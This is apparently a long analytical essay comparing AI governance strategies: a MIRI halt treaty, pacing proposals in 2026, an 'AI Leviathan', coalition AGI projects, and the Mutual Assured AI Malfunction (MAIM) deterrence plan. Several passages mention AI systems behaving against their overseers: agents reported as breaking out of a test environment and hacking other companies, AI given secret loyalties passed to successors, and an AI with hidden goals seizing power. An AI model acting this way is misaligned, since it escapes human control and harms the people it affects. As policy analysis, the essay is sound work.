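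The draft treaty is meant to stop AI progress before any system can automate AI research. Once a system can, someone could use an existing model to find more efficient algorithms, so governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is already speeding up this research considerably. A treaty signed now would probably need the more invasive controls that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

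### Other designs

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) proposes capping computing power for running AI systems as well as for training them. Both caps would be written into law and, where possible, built into the chips, much as security features are built into phones. Aguirre's main concern is AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Developers of such systems would be liable for any harm, even if they had not been careless, while developers of more limited systems would have some legal protection. The riskiest systems would need extensive safety guarantees before anyone built them.

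Aguirre would encourage "Tool AI", which may be extremely capable but does not have all three dangerous properties at full strength. This gives companies more freedom than MIRI's treaty, which is meant to stop general AI from becoming more capable at all. But the boundary may be hard to enforce, because a user can make a general-purpose model more autonomous just by letting it run longer without supervision, and a limit on total computing power would not necessarily catch this.

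*A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2024) divides the task into three phases. In the first, called Safety, countries prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, Stability, they build international institutions that can keep the ban from collapsing. The third, Flourishing, is for developing the science needed to build powerful AI that stays under human control. MIRI's treaty has no such timetable, and would last until its members judged the danger to be over.

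*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier MIRI report, proposes a less drastic first step. Governments would build an *Off Switch*, the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI work worldwide whenever they decide to. People who doubt that AI will turn on humanity could still support this, since the same powers would help against terrorists.

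If governments used the Off Switch, the resulting Halt would have up to three stages. The first would deal with any emergency, such as an AI system that has escaped from its developers. The second would be a pause of months or years, perhaps only in the United States at first, while governments negotiate. The third would be a global moratorium lasting years, decades or centuries.

Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three other scenarios. In the US National Project scenario, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere, though racing may be self-defeating. In the Light-Touch scenario, private companies continue developing AI with little government intervention. In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, countries hold back each other's AI development by threatening to disrupt dangerous projects. The table gives Barnett and Scher's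 ratings of the risks.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, and the first row seems to describe a Halt that works. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving one separately, among the plan's disadvantages. A government choosing a strategy also has to consider a failed Halt, which might return the world to the Light-Touch scenario or push the great powers into a race with less trust than before. Building the Off Switch first is a sensible response because most of its parts would be useful even if the negotiations failed.

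### A limit that has to keep falling

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. A fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore permits more capable models every year. To hold capability steady, governments would have to cut both the limit and the number of chips that people may keep unmonitored by two-thirds each year.

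The table compares this with a research ban that slows progress to 20 per cent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Years after the treaty | Training limit if algorithms improve 3× a year | Unmonitored H100s allowed | Training limit if they improve 1.2× a year | Unmonitored H100s allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 | 6.9 × 10²³ | 11 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.07 | 4.0 × 10²³ | 6.4 |
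| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0003 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 2.6 |

At the historical rate of progress, a single H100 would exceed the allowance after about two and a half years. Inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because training any useful model must take some minimum amount of computation, but nobody knows the minimum. This design therefore needs the research ban to slow progress. If progress were 20 per cent a year, a single chip would stay within the allowance for about 15 years.

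Cheaper chips make the problem worse. If the price of computing keeps falling by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, sixteen H100s' worth of computing power will cost about $1,700 to $83,000 after ten years. In the slower scenario, people could by then keep only 2.6 H100s' worth unmonitored, which would cost about $270 to $13,500. A moratorium might slow the fall in prices by reducing demand for AI chips, but it would also have to stop countries from building their own chip factories.

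Progress may also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2. A secret discovery of that size would immediately reduce the safe allowance from sixteen chips to about two, and inspectors might have no warning. A different approach to AI might need so little computing power that chip controls would hardly matter.

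Some developments could work in the other direction. Barnett and Scher suggest that new algorithms may become harder to find, especially for people who cannot run large experiments. Private research might also get so far ahead of public knowledge that outsiders could not easily catch up, although somebody would have to guard what the companies already knew during a moratorium.

### A pause or a secure state?

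Barnett and Scher describe a Halt as "not a complete strategy". It is meant to gain time for other work, so it is better understood as a step toward existential security than as a form of it. The arithmetic above supports this view. As the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls, more people become able to break the rules, and the yearly chance of failure probably rises unless enforcement improves just as fast.

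Whether a waystation is good enough depends on whether researchers learn how to build superintelligence safely before the halt collapses. Suppose the halt has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, and researchers have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding each year. The chance that they succeed first is about 5/(5 + 2), or 71 per cent. If the problem is so hard that their yearly chance is only 1 per cent, this drops to a third. A collapse would not necessarily be a catastrophe, since people would have learned something in the meantime, but it could start a race with much cheaper tools.

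Governments could make a halt more secure by lengthening the *breakout time*, the time a country would need to build dangerous AI once it stopped complying. MIRI's treaty lets existing chips remain in use, so a country that seized its monitored data centres might need very little time. If members dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. But dismantling them would deprive everyone of the AI services they already use, and Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version as a compromise.

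The historical precedents are mixed. Barnett and Scher cite the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals and the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed the latter and then ran a vast secret weapons programme, which the convention had no inspectors to find. MIRI's treaty is much stricter about verification, but AI is far more useful than the chemicals or the pathogens, so the temptation to cheat would be greater.

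### Who decides that it is safe to resume

A halt that is meant to end needs a rule for ending it. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- a strong research field with a record, over years, of solving alignment problems
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
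- a cautious development project under global monitoring

World leaders might also require solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. These demands are reasonable, but none is precise enough to settle a dispute. For example, how many years of success would be enough, and how many dissenting experts would break a consensus?

It would also be hard to gather evidence on whether raising the limit is safe. Researchers can test their methods only on permitted systems, which are far less capable than the ones they would need to judge. Barnett and Scher admit that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving the known problems with confidence. A monitored international project could raise the limit in small steps and study each new generation before going further. This would produce better evidence, but each step would carry some danger, and the project would be a tempting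 target for theft or a seizure of power.

Under the draft treaty, an Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its initial members would be China and the United States, and it could admit others. A small council can act quickly, but this one would let two governments make a decision that affects everyone, and either might favour resuming development when it expected to be ahead. Aguirre thinks humanity as a whole should decide whether to build anything beyond tools, but the essay's summary doesn't explain how. Requiring worldwide consent would be fairer, but it would also make it easier for a minority to keep the ban in place after the danger had passed.

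The more often the council reviews whether to resume, the more likely it is to resume too early. If it votes to wait, it can reconsider next year, but a decision to build superintelligence may be irreversible. Suppose the methods are still unsafe and each annual review has a 3 per cent chance of wrongly approving them. The chance of at least one such mistake within 20 years is about 46 per cent. Reviewing every five years would reduce this to about 11 per cent, but would mean a longer delay if the methods turned out to be safe soon after a review.

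The council might also face a choice that none of the conditions covers. If it suspected a secret project, it would have to weigh the danger of letting that project succeed against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues mention this dilemma but offer no rule for resolving it. A government that expected its rivals to abandon the treaty might start preparing early, which would make its rivals' suspicions correct.

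### What a halt would cost

Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Aguirre replies that Tool AI could provide such benefits without superintelligence, and MIRI's treaty would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. If they are right, the loss from a halt would be modest, but it could be very large if the best medical research needs general systems more capable than today's.

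By a rough calculation, a ten-year halt would have to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI by about 1.5 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, 60 million people would die during the delay whom AI would have saved. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today, so the halt would have to cut the risk by about 0.75 points to make up for those deaths. It would also have to offset the roughly 0.7 points of risk from other sources that ten years of waiting adds, on the earlier assumption of 7 per cent per century.

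By the same reasoning, a fifty-year halt would have to reduce the risk by about 7 percentage points. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate of 10 per cent for AI risk should want a halt that long only if it would remove most of the danger. Someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent could accept it much more readily. The deaths caused by delay also matter less to people who give great weight to future generations, since a delay of decades is short compared with the future that extinction would prevent. For them, the fifty-year halt would have to reduce the risk by only about 3.6 points.

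Scher and colleagues acknowledge further drawbacks. The United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might reveal secrets, and companies and investors would lose money. Governments could also abuse their control over chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is worse in this respect, because superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. That comparison is persuasive only if the halt eventually leads to a fairer arrangement, because a government could otherwise use the treaty to entrench itself before superintelligence arrives.

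### Pacing in 2026

The political debate in 2026 has mostly been about *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the development of AI capabilities without stopping it. In July OpenAI revealed that some of its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. The incident led OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

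A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. Much of the text appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories warned that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. This is close to asking for part of an Off Switch, but they did not call for a pause or propose a limit that would trigger one.

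Amodei's September essay went further and proposed a three-step plan. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two of alignment research with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

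This is a serious argument against halting too early, but not against halting now, because MIRI's treaty would let researchers keep studying the models that Amodei considers so informative. The disagreement is about whether a year or two would be enough, and whether anyone could enforce anything longer.

Critics doubted that the companies would restrain themselves. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei's comparison with bank supervision leaves out the government penalties that give it force, and that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. Later that month, six companies including Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page pact provides for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).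 President Trump called it "morally binding". The pact relies on self-regulation and encourages the companies to press ahead, so it is further from a halt than Amodei's plan.

In November, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The essay also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

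Anthropic adopted a small version of the speed limit itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

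The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers all this hopelessly inadequate. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver ought to stop but Amodei proposes only to go a little slower. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate today's AI from the critical level. Waiting 14 days at each generation would then add 12 weeks, and waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time Amodei hopes for. But the real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. Even the legal version has met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

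China and the United States have also begun to discuss AI risks. After a state visit in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. These steps are still far from a halt.

A hotline helps governments respond to an accident, but it doesn't limit what either side may build or let inspectors check what is being built. Agreeing to limits and inspections would be difficult, as Amodei's position shows. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while maintaining export controls on chips, so that democracies keep their lead. MIRI's treaty would require the United States to give up that lead and open its data centres to Chinese inspection. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept this all at once. Their staged version starts with transparency and confidence-building measures, which could include an incident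 hotline.

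## One authority that enforces safety

Governments enforcing a halt would have to stop violators with inspectors, sanctions and, as a last resort, military force. Convergence Analysis describes a strategy that gives this job to an *AI Leviathan*. This is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency that uses one, powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building dangerous AI. The name comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's 1651 book *Leviathan*, which argued that only a very strong sovereign could save people from constant war.

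Such an authority would be a *singleton*, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. It need not be a dictatorship, since a democratic world republic could be one, as could a superintelligent machine that enforced a few basic rules and otherwise left people alone. Any singleton could end arms races, but if it turned bad, "a whole civilization goes bad", and no neighbouring society would be left to outdo it. To provide existential security in Ord's sense, it would have to police more than AI, using the wider powers that Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world requires.

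### From a lead to lasting rule

The usual route to an AI Leviathan starts with a lead in AI, and a small lead may not be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a very advanced system might overwhelm a country using today's AI, but not one whose AI is only slightly behind. The leader would also have to protect its models, and the paper says current security cannot stop a state from stealing them.

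The leader then has to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, which Bostrom defines as a level of advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*). One route is military superiority. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence will give an advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". But the leader would also need to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons, perhaps by finding every submarine or shooting down every missile. If rivals could launch 500 warheads in retaliation, a defence that stopped 99 per cent of them would still let five through.

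The other route is economic. Suppose a country with a quarter of the world's output grows by 30 per cent a year while the rest grows by 3 per cent. It will overtake all other countries combined in under five years, and be ten times their size within fifteen. But RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* notes that rivals can invest and imitate, which tends to erode an early lead. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks and spying happen at human speed. If the leader were progressing at 100 times the normal rate and its secrets took a year to leak, its rivals would be a century of ordinary progress behind. This reply is stronger for ideas than for models, because a stolen model could immediately speed up the thief's research.

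With a decisive advantage, the leader could begin to enforce safety. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) imagine the leader disarming other militaries without bloodshed and stopping rival projects through persuasion, sabotage or force. It would still have to find those projects, even as the computing power they need falls, and act on every credible warning, including those about a friendly country.

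Finally, the authority has to stay in power and stay safe. AI-run institutions might last for millions of years, but every later generation of the enforcer's own AI would have to remain trustworthy. Convergence Analysis suggests that the strategy is not worthwhile if the first system is more likely to have dangerous goals than a moratorium is to succeed without it. This seems to be the wrong comparison, because the risk from the system should be compared with the chance that the moratorium fails. If the system had a 30 per cent chance of having dangerous goals and a moratorium had a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, Convergence Analysis's rule would reject a plan with a 70 per cent chance of success in favour of one with a 20 per cent chance. The comparison should also account for how bad each failure would be, since a moratorium that collapses after thirty years has still gained thirty years,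 while people might never recover from an AI Leviathan that turned against them.

### The Manhattan Trap

A company or a state might create an AI Leviathan by being the first to build AGI. MacAskill and Hadshar think such a project could become a world government without anyone planning it. Somebody has to decide whom the AI obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. MacAskill and Hadshar think a company is less likely than a government to gain this power, because the government of its country has an army and can take over the project.

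Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a national race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They grant its supporters the assumption that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which would require both a sudden leap in capability and a way to overcome nuclear deterrence. They also grant that states are rational, understand what is at stake and put their own survival first. A state would have no reason to race unless these assumptions held, but the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

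One danger is war, because a rival has a reason to strike before the project finishes. It might try to limit the conflict by attacking data centres with cyber weapons or conventional missiles. In a war game that modelled such a race, the states that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid a serious risk of war:

- **Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do.** In that case they are not racing, so the leader has no need to race either.
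- **It hides its progress.** This is unlikely to work, because a project of this size would reveal itself through its construction, energy use and supply chains.
- **Its rivals think they can still win.** The race would then be so close that nobody could afford to slow down for safety.

The leader loses its lead if spies can steal its models, but security good enough to stop them gives its rivals more reason to attack.

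A race also makes losing control of the AI more dangerous. A system that could defeat the world's armies could also defeat the country that built it. One system would get that far ahead of the others only through very rapid progress, which would leave researchers little time to check that their control methods still worked.

Even if the system obeyed its makers, it would give them the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A project meant to defend democracy could leave democracy dependent on the goodwill of a few officials or executives.

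For these reasons, Katzke and Futerman call the race a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. They reject the common view that it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building no matter what the other does. The table shows the value of each outcome to one state in their example.

| | If its rival holds back | If its rival builds |
|---|---|---|
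| The state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The state builds | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and building is worth 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even inspections that are far from perfect could make cooperation possible.

The result depends heavily on how bad it is to be the only one who holds back. If that outcome were worth −50 instead of 0, a state would have to be about 86 per cent sure that its rival would hold back too. If a race between the two were also nearly as bad, at −40, the figure would fall to about 56 per cent. Katzke and Futerman treat being at a rival's mercy as one of the worst possible outcomes, so the 11 per cent figure is probably too low.

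### Relaxing the assumptions

If superintelligence gave nobody a decisive advantage, countries would have much less reason to race for it, but no single country could impose an AI Leviathan. If one country pulled ahead gradually, Katzke and Futerman expect that its rivals would copy it or intervene before its lead became decisive. But a country that outgrew the others economically would break no international rule, and its rivals might never have an obvious moment to attack. Their argument is therefore weaker against a patient economic leader than against a country running a crash programme.

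War would be less likely if rivals did not know the stakes. Katzke and Futerman reply that there would then be no reason to race, but this is true only of a government that wants superintelligence because its rivals do. A government that wanted to stop anyone from ever building dangerous AI would still have a reason to go first, and doing so would be safer if its rivals were unaware. Rivals probably do know the stakes now, since China and the United States are already discussing AI risks.

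States may also want more than survival. If building alone were worth 12 to a state instead of 2, it would do better to build whether or not its rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Leaders also have their own interests, so a president who expected to control the system might gain from a race that was bad for the country.

If AI is instead easy to control, a race to build it becomes more attractive, but easy control does not prevent a war or a coup. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the two outcomes are equally bad, building looks safer. But if the race also carried a separate 15 per cent chance of a ruinous war, the total risk from building would be 23.5 per cent (1 − 0.9 ×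 0.85), and not building would look safer. Perfect control would cut the risk from building to 15 per cent, making it look safer again.

War is not certain either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war, but argues that they might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They would be especially likely to take that risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Sarah Kreps is more hopeful. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable.

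A leader might also be able to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers measures such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules an AI follows, and using hardware to keep AI systems from having certain capabilities. These measures could make an ordinary lead less threatening. But an AI Leviathan has to be able to override other countries' decisions about AI, so its makers could not honestly promise to fully respect their sovereignty.

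### A coalition of democracies

Sharing control among several governments would make it harder for one leader to turn the authority into a dictatorship. MacAskill and Hadshar suppose that any democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to do so. If four leaders had to agree, and their intentions were independent, the chance would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. One reader objected that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so the same political movement might win power in several countries. Even a 2 per cent chance of this would be more than ten times the calculated risk.

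MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a coalition of democracies to a global democracy, partly because the United States is unlikely to give up so much power. They also argue that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing hundreds of millions of people adds much more moral diversity than expanding that coalition to represent all eight billion. Even if they are right, billions of people would have no say in an authority that ruled them.

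Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses the satellite organisation Intelsat as its model. Under Intelsat's initial, interim agreements, the United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of members with another 12.5 per cent. The later, definitive agreements capped the American share at 40 per cent.

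Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this design to AI, while warning that the details are almost certainly wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's permission to train any model above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's treaty. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

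Other safeguards would make it harder for the United States to seize the project. Half the computing power would be outside the country, and the founders would all have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock it.

The voting rules may constrain the United States less than they appear to. Companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the shares, but only countries could vote. If companies bought all of these and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or about 67.5 per cent, which is enough for a two-thirds majority on its own. The only check on its votes would then be the requirement for the founders' separate approval, which the draft treaty at the end of Forethought's proposal leaves out.

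Intelsat also had no power to overthrow its members. A project with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to renegotiate when its interim agreement ended, so the founders would have to secure joint control well before then.

A coalition would not escape the Manhattan Trap either, because China would face several powerful rivals acting together instead of one. Forethought proposes inviting China to join as a non-founding member, and offering countries outside the project a share of the profits, access to some of the project's AI and promises to respect their sovereignty. This would give them something to lose by attacking, but they would have to trust the coalition to keep its promises once nobody could enforce them.

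### An authority created by general agreement

If all the major powers created the authority together, none would need to attack it to avoid being conquered. In a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, Bostrom suggests that rival powers might create a "superintelligent Leviathan" to enforce their treaties after the transition to advanced AI. Its creators might be superintelligent by then, which would improve their chances of designing an enforcer that served them all.

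This plan requires the powers to reach that point without a war or a decisive victory. An earlier agreement would avoid the wait, but the founders would have less help designing the system. Convergence Analysis admits that the plan leaves basic questions open, including who should build the enforcer and what humanity's collective interests are. A project run by the United Nations would have more legitimacy than one run by a coalition of democracies, but Forethought thinks it would be less feasible and more vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council.

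Public support could grow after a disaster. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations each came out of a world war. However, states cannot count on a disaster that is bad enough to unite them but leaves them able to recover.

The powers would probably find it easier to agree on a narrow authority that could stop dangerous AI projects but had no other role. It would still need to be stronger than any member that might resist, and the members would have to trust that nobody could use that strength for anything else.

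### Capture by a small group

A few people might take over the authority, however it was set up. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains why advanced AI would make this easier. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only them. Someone inside an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty, which those systems could build into their successors. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, break into military systems or plan a takeover. They might not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

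A coup might not leave humans in charge for long. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI with power, with few people to help control it. An AI that secretly had other goals would then have an ideal chance to take over.

To prevent coups, Forethought recommends training AI to refuse to help with them, buying military AI from several suppliers, checking models for secret loyalties, designing security that even senior executives cannot bypass, and making sure that no one person directs enough military AI to seize power. An AI Leviathan would make several of these safeguards harder to apply. If one project is far ahead of everyone else, outsiders may not know enough to inspect its systems, and the project cannot rely on its own AI to inspect them if that AI might be disloyal. Forethought therefore advises against centralising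 AI development unless necessary to reduce other risks.

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Samuel Hammond describes liberal democracy as balanced between a global AI Leviathan that watches everyone and the collapse of the state. He prefers a "constrained AI Leviathan", which would preserve liberty while keeping government strong enough to maintain order. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) develops the idea and recommends technical safeguards and institutions that keep meaningful human oversight.

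Convergence Analysis doubts that a limited Leviathan could enforce a moratorium as effectively. Malicious or unwise people can exploit human control, and each extra approval required gives someone another chance to block a necessary action. Suppose nine founders control the enforcer, and each has a 10 per cent chance of joining a plot to misuse it and a 20 per cent chance of failing to approve a justified action in time. If their choices are independent, the number of approvals required affects the two risks as follows.

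| Approvals required | Chance that enough founders join a plot | Chance that they block a justified action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61% | Less than 0.0001% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 2% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.006% | 9% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 26% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.0000001% | 87% |

On these invented figures, requiring five or six approvals protects well against a plot and still allows most justified actions. Stronger checks do weaken enforcement, as the objection says, but that does not justify giving one person sole control. Nine per cent may still be far too high if a single missed project could cause extinction. If all the founders rely on the same AI for advice and it has a secret loyalty, it could mislead them all, whatever the voting rule.

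Kill switches create the opposite problem. If any founder could use one alone, and each had a 5 per cent chance of doing so because of a threat, a bribe or a hack, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be 37 per cent. Requiring several founders to act together would reduce this risk, but would make it harder to stop an enforcer that the wrong people already controlled.

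## Deterrence and treaties between AI powers

Several countries might each build advanced AI without submitting to a single authority. They could restrain one another by threatening sabotage or by signing treaties that AI systems enforce.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed the best-known plan for deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that seeks sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. States that expect this have little reason to try.

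The name MAIM, short for mutual assured AI malfunction, echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could retaliate. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to make a rival's project fail rather than to punish the rival afterwards. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. It adds that MAIM could work even if nobody knew who was behind the sabotage, because the risk of failure is what deters states.

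Sabotage could escalate in steps, which would give the other side chances to back down. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney lists steps China might take against an American project, starting with cyberattacks and moving through cutting cables, assassinating researchers and firing missiles at data centres. The last step is nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across the continent. Delaney suggests that anyone who wants MAIM to work should build data centres in remote places and leave them somewhat open to cyberattack, so that a frightened rival could sabotage them without using missiles.

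### What the threat depends on

For MAIM to work, states must be able to see each other's projects and disrupt them. They must also share an idea of what will provoke an attack, and their leaders must respond to the risks. All of these conditions are in doubt.

The largest data centres are hard to hide, but counting chips does not show how close a project is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that cost considerably less to develop than its American rivals, partly because of better algorithms. Senior American officials said it had surprised them. The United States might also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, and attack.

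Access to a company's internal data would not remove the uncertainty. Even with such access at Anthropic, METR produced widely varying estimates of how much the company's progress had sped up. Foreign spies would usually know less than METR did, and any who learned more could steal the company's methods as well as report on them.

Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections to supplement spying, and expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to attack a project at the right moment until it has the inspections that the threat is supposed to win.

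Disrupting a rival's AI project is easier than stopping it. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that leading data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, that most AI companies have lax security, and that the supply of advanced chips is fragile. But developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to destroy Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed progress but never stopped it. Researchers would also keep what they had learned after their hardware was destroyed, and if better algorithms reduced the number of chips they needed, they could start again in more places.

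States could also protect their projects by hardening or dispersing them. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

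Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without being decisive, because it would force a rival to spend money on protection, and a rival that hardened its project and refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a good argument that sabotage could slow a race, but if sabotage can't stop the project, deterrence has to rely on the threat of a wider war, which MIRI considers much more dangerous.

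It is also unclear what should provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, expect a "salami slicing" problem, where a state approaches superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. AI already speeds up research at Anthropic considerably, so full automation might be one more small step.

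Hendrycks and Khoja respond that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also think vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. However, a country can easily avoid attacking a power grid, whereas AI companies move toward automated research just by improving their products. The American threat could also protect an American AI project. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China might risk nuclear war by sabotaging one.

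Finally, leaders have to take superintelligence seriously before they will risk a war to prevent it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that many will dismiss it as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. Others might take it seriously but refuse to back down because they fear looking weak.

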